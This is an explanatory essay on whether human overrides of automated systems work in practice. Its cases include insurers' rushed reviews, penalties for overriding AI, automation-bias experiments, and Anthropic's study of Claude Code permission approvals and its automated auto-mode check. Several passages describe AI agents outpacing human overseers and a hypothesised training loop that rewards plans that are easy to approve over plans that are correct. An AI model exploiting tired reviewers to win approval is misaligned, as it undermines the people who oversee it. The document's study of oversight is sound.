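Another US investigation, open since September 2025, covers about 174,000 Tesla Model Ys whose doors would not open from outside when the battery was weak. Wallstreet-online's *Teslas Türgriff-Problem* described it as still under way in late October 2026. An inside release does not help a rescuer if the occupant is unconscious. The same article reports that two teenagers died in the back of a Model S in Germany in 2022 when the rear doors would not open. Experts from Dekra, a German inspection company, concluded that rescuers could still have got them out if the doors had worked.

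The SAFE Exit Act, a bill in Congress, would require manual releases in cars with electronic doors. Digital Trends' *Tesla’s hidden door problem might end up fixing every car in America* reports that supporters cite 15 deaths linked to hard-to-find releases and that the bill had not passed by July.

China has moved faster. On 21 August 2026, nine carmakers announced recalls of about 4.3 million vehicles, nearly 3 million of them Teslas. The stated defect was that the interior emergency releases were similar in colour to the surrounding trim (Huang, 2026, *Tesla, Eight Other Carmakers Issue China’s Largest NEV Recall*). Tesla's remedy is a warning label and a software update that lowers the windows after a crash.

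Tracing the control reveals a weakness in the update. Metro Today's *Portiere, il rischio nascosto* reports that the windows come down only if the airbags have fired, the car has stopped and it still has low-voltage power. Losing that power is what makes the mechanical release necessary. The update will help when a crash jams the doors or leaves the occupants confused but doesn't cut the power. If the car loses all power, only the label can help, and only the people inside who can see it will benefit.

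A new Chinese rule requires cars sold there from 1 January 2027 to have a mechanical release on both the inside and the outside of the door, though models that regulators have already approved have until January 2029, according to *China recalls 4.3 million cars over hidden door handles* (2026). American rules are further off and would probably apply only to new designs. Engineering difficulty is an unlikely reason for the delay, since Tesla already fits more prominent mechanical releases to some of the cars it sells in China, according to Digital Trends.

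## Checking whether the person is allowed to disagree

An override can pass every mechanical test and still be useless because the operator's employer discourages its use. A claims reviewer may have a button that overturns the computer's decision but only a few seconds to find a reason for pressing it, or her manager may mark her down whenever she does. Inspecting the software would reveal neither problem, so the inspector has to look at the reviewer's targets and her access to the case file, and find out what happened to the last colleague who overturned a decision.

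*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) lists "fictional human oversight" among the hidden risks of AI systems. It argues that an organisation can keep human review in name while its reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. This can happen without a written rule against overrides.

### Quotas, short reviews and missing evidence

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with the tax office's figures, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice. Employees were responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. Management set those targets, although the EDPS treats this as a problem with the employees' intentions.

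A time limit can have the same effect. Social media companies often use subcontractors to review posts flagged by software, and the moderators must judge how harmful each post is within seconds. Whether that is enough time depends on the question. The EDPS points out that a reviewer needs less time to check that a picture shows a person driving than to decide whether the driver is breaking the law.

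Some reviewers have the time but lack the information they need. In the Polish job centres, the way the profiling system presented its results made it hard for advisers to judge whether those results were accurate or suited the job seeker. When the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

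Needing permission to disagree is a subtler obstacle. If a caseworker needs a supervisor's signature to reject a recommendation but not to accept it, she has to have an extra conversation every time she rejects one. The supervisor also becomes the real operator, so an inspector has to check whether the supervisor has the time and evidence to decide.

Removing such obstacles may not be enough. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received recommendations from either an AI system designed to reduce bias or one that was not. The EDPS reports that participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implied. A manager who wants employees to override unfair results probably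 has to tell them so.

### Cigna and UnitedHealth

In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system called PxDx. The system looks for mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the procedures that Cigna will pay for. At 1.2 seconds each, a doctor would get through

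3,600 / 1.2 = 3,000

claims an hour. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, so the average makes sense only if doctors were signing off claims in batches.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine procedures. It added that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. The timing affects how much harm a wrong denial does, although the patient may still get the bill. It doesn't show that a doctor used any judgment. If matching the codes is as simple as Cigna says, a computer could do it alone, and the doctor's signature adds only the appearance of a medical decision. The 1.2-second figure doesn't show how many denials were wrong.

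UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need nursing home care after leaving hospital. STAT, a health news site, reported in November 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that is a margin of just under five hours. A case manager who thought a patient needed two more days could not allow them without missing the target. If the target applied to her average across all patients, she could allow the extra days, but only by sending other patients home early.

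UnitedHealth said that nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. It said that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This can be true even if STAT's report is also true, because the company was describing who makes the final decision, and the report is about what happens to employees whose decisions differ from the prediction. Families of patients sued, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed. The most useful evidence would be the company's records of how often stays differed from the prediction and how managers treated the staff responsible.

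### Penalties for being right

Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam, of the Frankfurt School and ESMT Berlin, ran a laboratory experiment on how managers treat people who override an AI. Decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgment. Managers then set their bonuses. According to ResponseSource's *Workers are punished for ignoring AI advice*, a press release about the research, managers paid lower bonuses to people who overrode the AI, even when the override led to a better result. The release gives no figures for the size of the penalty. *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, a blog post on what appears to be the same study, adds that managers were especially likely to punish an override that ended badly.

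Punishing every override has a very different effect from punishing only the bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employee earns a bonus of 100 whenever a decision turns out well, and that following the machine turns out well 60% of the time. With no penalty, she should override whenever her own choice has a better than 60% chance of success. Now suppose her manager deducts 50 for each override that turns out badly. If her choice has a probability *p* of success, overriding pays only when

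100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > 60, so *p* > 110/150 ≈ 73%.

If she is 70% sure of her own choice, she will follow a machine she believes is right only 60% of the time. Over 100 such cases, the organisation loses about ten good outcomes. If the manager deducts 50 for every override, good or bad, the condition becomes 100*p* − 50 > 60. This would require *p* to be more than 110%, so she will never override the machine, even when she is certain it is wrong.

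Managers may not intend this. A manager often can't see what the employee knew, and if the machine is usually right, an override may look careless. The researchers also suspect that some managers defer to the machine to avoid being blamed themselves. They suggest giving managers better ways to assess why an employee overrode the machine, and rewarding the quality of the decision rather than only its outcome.

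Even without formal penalties, people can be deterred from overriding a system. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' experience with workplace AI, one participant said that after the AI makes a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Another missed the contact with managers and colleagues that the AI had replaced. Losing that contact also left fewer people to raise a concern with. The managers reasonably worried that one person's deviation could disrupt the work of others who depended on that person.

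Being watched can also push people away from the machine. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images using AI recommendations. Feedback from a human-resources evaluator affected their chances of getting more work. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, the workers followed its advice less often and performed worse. They presumably feared looking dependent on it, while the decision-makers in the German experiment had reason to fear looking disobedient. Both groups had an incentive to consider how a choice would look as well as whether it was right.

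Paying people to check the machine has drawbacks too. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people with no incentive to verify AI recommendations tend to accept them, even where their own judgment would give a better result. A bonus linked to the AI's confidence improved the joint performance of people and AI. But it increased mental effort, reduced the number of tasks people completed, and could lead them to rely less on the AI even when the AI was clearly better.

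### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, with little direction from the user. Many agents ask for the user's approval before they act, and the user usually has full authority to refuse. But the user also wants the task finished, and each refusal delays it.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission requests. Like the 95% agreement rate for VioGén, that number doesn't prove carelessness by itself. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Some of those rejections are probably about taste, not danger, but they show that people do disagree when they have something substantial to judge.

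Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped permission checks.

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

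| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Because of this overlap, the testers would have added little to the automated check. Requiring every command to pass both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely cause of the drop, though testers who got through that many requests may also have clicked faster from the start.

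Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits if its agent can work longer without interruption. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files were at risk. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic supports the result with data from real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

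Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps. The automated check now allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A user can also leave auto mode or run a blocked command herself. She can therefore overrule the check when it is too strict, but she has little chance to stop a command it wrongly allows, because the command runs before she sees it. The check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

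*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (August 2026), argues that the problem goes beyond tired users because "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and tool commands faster than she can read them. Over time she approves more while understanding less, and the skills she would need to intervene decline.

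They also describe a way in which weak approval could make later agents harder to supervise:

1. A tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident.
2. The developer counts the approval as evidence that the plan was good, and uses it in training or evaluation.
3. Training then favours agents whose plans are easy to approve over agents whose plans are right.
4. The next user faces an agent that is better at getting approval, and examines it less.

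Good evidence, including the Anthropic study, supports the first step. The complete loop is a hypothesis, and a developer could weaken it by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the action was correct.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to read, while the user of an agent has to authorise an action within a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents improve. A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues accept that these would help, but a tired reviewer may not read an explanation, and better software doesn't stop an employer from paying for volume.

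They suggest separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from approval, and dropping productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They would also set limits within which an agent can act alone, and group related actions so that a person can judge them together. The 39% rejection rate for plans gives some support to grouping. Kasneci and Kasneci propose a similar division by risk, in which software handles low-risk actions, a person confirms medium-risk ones with the evidence in front of her, and high-risk ones need independent verification. Both proposals leave a person fewer decisions to make, which seems more promising than asking her to pay closer attention to hundreds.

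### The moral crumple zone

A user who approves a dangerous command leaves a record that a person authorised it. This puts her in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

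The first fatal crash of a self-driving test car is a disputed example. In March 2018 an Uber vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. The NTSB found that her distraction kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers were supervising. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. She had working brakes and a clear duty to watch the road, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had designed a job that consisted mostly of waiting, and Elish's concern is that the last person who could have acted can end up with all the blame.

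An inspector can check whether an operator is allowed to disagree with the machine by asking what happens to her if she overrides it when it was right, and if she fails to override it when it was wrong. If her employer would punish her for both but gives her no way to tell whether the machine is right, the override mainly protects the employer.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, made a broader objection in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies that called for human oversight of these systems. He argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, because they don't reliably judge an algorithm's quality or correct its errors well. Requiring oversight anyway, he argued, can legitimise a flawed system. An agency can answer its critics by pointing to the human reviewer, and the reviewer takes the blame when something goes wrong.

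IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments, is the kind of case Green has in mind, although it was not a government system. According to the EDPS, Watson's providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it. The EDPS also warns that relying on human checks can lead an organisation to put off testing and improving the software.

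Green would therefore require the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then have a chance to review both.

The usual reply is that someone still needs the power to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers cannot list every way an agent might fail before release, so someone has to be able to respond to failures nobody tested for. A person refused a benefit also needs someone who can consider a fact the computer left out and change the result. If the claimant is told who that official is, and the official has real authority, the claimant knows whom to ask and the agency cannot say that the computer decided.

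This reply is persuasive, but it supports human review only when the official can change the outcome in practice, and Green objects to assuming that such an official exists. An agency could satisfy both sides by asking whether it would still use the algorithm if reviewers caught only as many errors as they catch in tests. If not, it needs to improve the algorithm before adding another reviewer.

### What the law counts as human intervention

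Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent, but even then the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The word "solely" gives organisations an incentive to add a nominal reviewer to avoid the article. European data protection authorities have said in guidance that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

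The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman credit, and she asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about the score it had given her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 still applies when a bank employee makes the final decision but almost always follows the score.

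Uber deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud and said that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human review was little more than symbolic and that the drivers had not had a proper chance to give their side. Under this ruling, a company that relies on human review needs evidence of what its reviewers considered, beyond a statement that they exist.

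Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of checking other evidence. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output, and to stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind barely address whether an overseer can realistically do all this at every decision.

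The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act allows more solely automated decisions than the GDPR does, so the test often determines whether people get safeguards, such as the right to human intervention, rather than whether the decision is lawful.

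| Standard | What would count as a real override |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers the relevant evidence |
| SCHUFA judgment | A lender's employee who gives other evidence real weight, so that the score doesn't largely settle the result |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | A review whose substance the company can demonstrate |
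| AI Act, Article 14 | A system that lets a trained overseer understand, reject, reverse and stop what it does |
| UK Act of 2025 | A person who takes a meaningful part in making the decision |

European law doesn't govern how Cigna and UnitedHealth treat American patients, but it offers a useful comparison. A 1.2-second review would be hard to defend under the Amsterdam ruling, even if the doctor had full authority to pay the claim. UnitedHealth's reply that nH Predict is only a guide resembles SCHUFA's argument that it only supplied scores. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a court would ask how much the staff relied on the prediction, and a target of staying within 1% of it would be powerful evidence that they relied on it heavily.

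## Checking whether the operator will notice the fault and be able to act

An operator can fail to correct a fault even when the override works and her employer lets her use it. She may not be looking when the fault happens, or she may have forgotten how to do the task by hand. Both become more likely the longer the machine works well. The operator of a reliable system has also dealt with few faults, so her record is a poor guide to how she will handle the next one.

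### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation, including use and misuse. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off, as when John Glenn switched to manual control in orbit. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead the operator to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A quicker override would not have helped, because the crew already had a day to correct the course.

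Disuse, or neglecting automation that would help, often follows too many false alarms. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without properly considering how people will perform afterwards, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Boeing's MCAS is a fair example, since it left the pilots to deal with any false reading from its one sensor.

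Parasuraman and Riley point out that automating a task without due regard for how it affects the operator (which they call "abuse") can encourage her to rely on the automation too much ("misuse"). An operator may miss a fault because she is careless, or because nobody could do her job well.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to create exactly this kind of job. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument has seven steps:

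1. Designers automate whatever they can, often because they think the operator is unreliable. The operator keeps the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires unusual skill. Something has probably gone wrong with the process already, so the usual actions may not work. The operator ought to be more skilled than average at that moment, and less busy.
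3. Physical skill fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions. One who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from her own corrections.
4. Knowledge fades as well. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute.
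5. The operator lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to act at once when an alarm sounds must decide without that.
6. Nobody can watch closely for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.
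7. Even an attentive operator can't check a computer's decisions in real time if it works faster than she does and takes more into account. She can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If her employer installed the computer because her judgment wasn't good enough, her sense of what is acceptable is a weak test.

Bainbridge argues that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already controlling the process could do. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

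The last step is too general. An operator can often check an answer that she could not have produced. For example, a passenger who doesn't know the way can still see that the satnav is directing the car into a river. A computer that is better on average may also make mistakes that are obvious to a person. But the last step does hold for many decisions that have no obvious right answer, such as how long a patient should stay in a nursing home.

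Bainbridge also cites results that complicate her case. In one comparison, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a more complex cockpit simulator. In another, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal flying conditions but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because they no longer had to steer while they thought. Automation can therefore give an operator time to think about a fault if the automation is still working and the fault is elsewhere.

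### Experiments on complacency

Researchers call it complacency when an operator checks a machine too seldom because it has been working well. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing malfunctions it missed.

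People detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the system was. So they were able to monitor it, but they did so less when they also had other work and the system behaved predictably. If an assessor asks an operator to do nothing but watch the machine for half an hour, the operator will detect failures much better than on a normal shift.

### Errors of omission and commission

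Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In an error of commission, she follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students in a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that told them when and how to respond to events. The researchers told all the students that the gauges were always right, and warned those with the aid that it could fail. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid followed about 65% of its false prompts. They missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events.

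Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives counts that match these rates. Each student faced 100 events in just over an hour. The aid was right about 88, gave no output on six and was wrong about six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
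| False prompts followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Received none |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students with the aid did better overall. They gained about 11.2 correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about 6.2 on the 12 where the aid failed. This counts every error equally. If errors on those 12 events cost more than

11.2 / 6.2 ≈ 1.8

times as much as errors on the others, the aid did more harm than good. In the experiment the failures fell on ordinary events. Outside it, machines may well fail most often in unusual situations, where mistakes tend to be more expensive.

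The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid. On average they thought it gave correct prompts about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make such errors and lead to the wrong remedy. In Skitka's questionnaire, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. That feeling may have contributed to the errors, but the students answered after the task, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

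### Do a second person and better training help?

In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, although the co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors of each kind as the students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each prompt made no difference either.

Training helped a little. Students given the usual instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six false prompts (64%). Those taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 (43%), but missed just as many events when the aid gave no prompt. Telling students only that they must verify each prompt had no reliable effect.

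*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that both experts and novices show automation bias, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Aviation Today describes a trial in which pilots on simulated flights received a false engine-fire message. Researchers had reminded them that five other signs could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they later said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

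In the pilots' defense, shutting down a healthy engine may be a less serious mistake than ignoring a real fire, because an airliner with several engines can fly without one, while a fire can destroy the aircraft. But by their own account they broke a rule they believed in. Asking an operator how she would respond to a false alarm is therefore a poor substitute for watching her respond to one.

### Returning to manual control

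An operator who notices the fault still needs to know what the process is doing and what it is likely to do next. Researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. People who only supervise tend to take in information passively, and they take longer to decide what to do when the automation fails. This is known as the out-of-the-loop problem, and leaving operators in control of more of the task reduces it.

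It also matters which part of the task operators keep. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment in which 30 people did a control task at various levels of automation. They recovered less well from a system failure when the automation had been carrying out the task for them. Designers often automate this part of the task and leave the operator to supervise, because they expect supervising to keep her informed.

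For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. This supports Bainbridge's claims about knowledge more than her claims about physical skill. If an examiner tells the pilot where to go and what has failed, the check flight doesn't test the skills these pilots found hardest.

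### Doctors and programmers who work with AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of loss in medicine. They studied Polish clinics that had begun using AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of patients after the clinics had introduced it than before.

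The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Once a clinic has AI, the patients examined without it may differ from those examined before, and the doctors may be busier. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who is used to a computer marking suspicious spots may search less carefully when it is off, and might recover as soon as someone pointed this out. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for some months, and then tested them all without it, would give much better evidence.

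The evidence is stronger that wrong advice from AI does harm while people are using it. Radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when software gives them a wrong recommendation. In Anthropic's 2026 test of programming agents, 86% of the professional testers approved a dangerous command. Skitka's students followed fewer false prompts, 65%, but they only had to glance at a gauge, while the testers had to read the command and understand what it would do.

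### Why a better machine can get worse supervision

An operator who checks a machine gives up time that she could spend on something else. The more reliable the machine is, the less often a check finds anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each check costs the operator 1 unit of effort and catches a fault 90% of the time, and that each fault she misses costs her 50. If a share *p* of the machine's decisions is wrong, checking is worth her while only when

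0.9 × 50 × *p* > 1, so *p* > 2.2%.

If the machine is wrong 5% of the time, the operator checks every decision. Out of 1,000 decisions, 50 are wrong and she misses 5 of them. If an engineer then cuts the error rate to 1%, she sensibly stops checking, and all 10 errors get through, twice as many as before, even though the machine makes a fifth as many mistakes.

The operator is still better off, because her total cost falls from 1,250 to 500. But a missed fault may cost her employer or the public much more than it costs her. If each one costs them 500, the combined cost of missed faults and checking rises from 3,500 to 5,000. It would have been 1,500 if she had kept checking the better machine.

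The example shows that supervision can get worse without anyone being lazy or irrational, although real operators don't do this calculation and few stop checking all at once. The effect also has a limit. If the machine made only 4 mistakes in 1,000, the operator would let fewer faults through than she did at the start, even if she never checked.

Loss of practice makes the problem worse. An operator who sees a fault once every two years may notice it as quickly as one who deals with faults every day, and still do the wrong thing. The experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared steady reliability with changing reliability over a few half-hour sessions, so it doesn't test this. It shows that people pay less attention to a predictable machine, but not how much further their attention and skill would fall over years with a highly reliable one.

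### How far the laboratory results apply

A professional in a real control room would probably do better than Skitka's laboratory participants, so there is good reason not to apply their percentages to her. They were students earning course credit, and nobody was hurt when they missed a gauge. The professional has more to lose, knows her equipment better and usually has alarms that don't depend on the system she is supervising.

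The automated aid in Skitka's study failed 12 times in about 67 minutes, or once every five or six minutes. An operator whose system fails once a year has far less reason to expect trouble. If the students in the study could not stay alert with a failure every few minutes, a plant operator seems unlikely to stay alert for months without one.

A missed fault doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. An operator with three tasks has to divide her attention among them, and she will miss some faults even if she divides it as well as possible. To show complacency, an assessor would have to show that she checked less often than the risk justified.

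In *We and It*, Chugunova and Sele (2020) reviewed 118 experiments on how people interact with machines and concluded that people are willing to rely on algorithmic support, sometimes too much, but dislike giving up their authority to decide. Results about advisory systems may therefore not hold for machines that act alone. Assessors can best use laboratory experiments to learn which errors to look for, but an assessor has to visit the site to find out how common those errors are.

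### What an assessor should observe on site

The best time to visit is during a quiet shift, preferably at night and with little notice. The assessor should stay for well over half an hour and record what else the operator is doing and how often she checks the machine's output against an independent source. A complete log is weak evidence of attention because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, as Bainbridge observes.

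The assessor can ask the operator to turn away from the screens and describe what the process is doing, what it will do in the next few minutes and which tasks the machine is handling. If her answers are wrong, she would have to work out what is happening during an emergency. If she can't say which tasks are hers, the design or the training is probably at fault.

The assessor also needs to find out what a fault would look like. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as the autopilot's trimming did on China Airlines 140. A display that shows only whether the process is on target will look normal while this happens, so the operator also needs to see how much the controller is compensating. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. The assessor can also ask who would notice if the alarm itself stopped working, and how.

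The assessor should next estimate how long a fault takes to become visible, how long the operator needs to notice and diagnose it, and how long her action takes to have an effect. If these add up to more than the time available, even a diligent operator will be too late. Bainbridge thinks manual shutdown is usable when the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the process.

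To judge skill, the assessor should ask when each operator last did the task by hand and whether anything was wrong with the process at the time. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Practice should include faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not, because someone who only follows written procedures won't know what to do when the procedures don't cover the fault.

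The assessor should test the newest person who works a shift alone, as well as the most experienced operators. A veteran may perform well because of training that the company no longer provides. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned their skills by running the same processes by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Operators sometimes find their own way to stay in practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. An assessor who finds something similar should ask the operators why they do it before recommending that anyone stop them.

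## Why operators distrust automation and override it needlessly

Even an alert and practised operator can make things worse by overriding a machine that was right. Her distrust often begins as a sensible reaction to many false alarms, or to seeing the machine make a mistake that she would not have made. But these experiences can leave her trusting the machine less than its record justifies.

### Matching trust to the machine

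Lee and See define trust as the attitude of expecting a machine to help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Trust influences whether people rely on the machine, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it. Trust is "calibrated" when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads people to rely on the machine when they shouldn't (misuse), and too little leads them to reject help it could give (disuse).

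Operators need to match their trust to a machine's reliability at each task, because it may be good at one job and poor at another. If a camera system works better by day than by night, an operator who trusts it equally at both times may be right about its overall accuracy, yet override it needlessly by day and follow it wrongly at night. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for trust that follows the particular function, mode or situation. People can make these distinctions. In experiments with simulated plants, a fault in one automatic controller did not make operators distrust similar controllers that worked independently.

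An operator who has not yet seen a new machine work often bases her trust on a description of what it is for. If the description led her to expect perfection, an ordinary error can make her stop using the machine. After a fault, trust declines gradually, then recovers gradually once the machine works again. A small fault with unpredictable effects damages trust more than a large constant one. This is reasonable, because an operator can allow for a gauge that always reads ten degrees too high.

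Operators can also go on distrusting automation after the fault that caused their distrust is gone. An operator who has switched to manual control can't see how well the automatic controller would have done, so she gets no evidence that it has improved. Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust does not fully recover when a controller becomes more reliable. She can still get that evidence from software that only highlights possible targets on a screen, because she sees what it highlights even when she ignores it.

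### Trust against self-confidence

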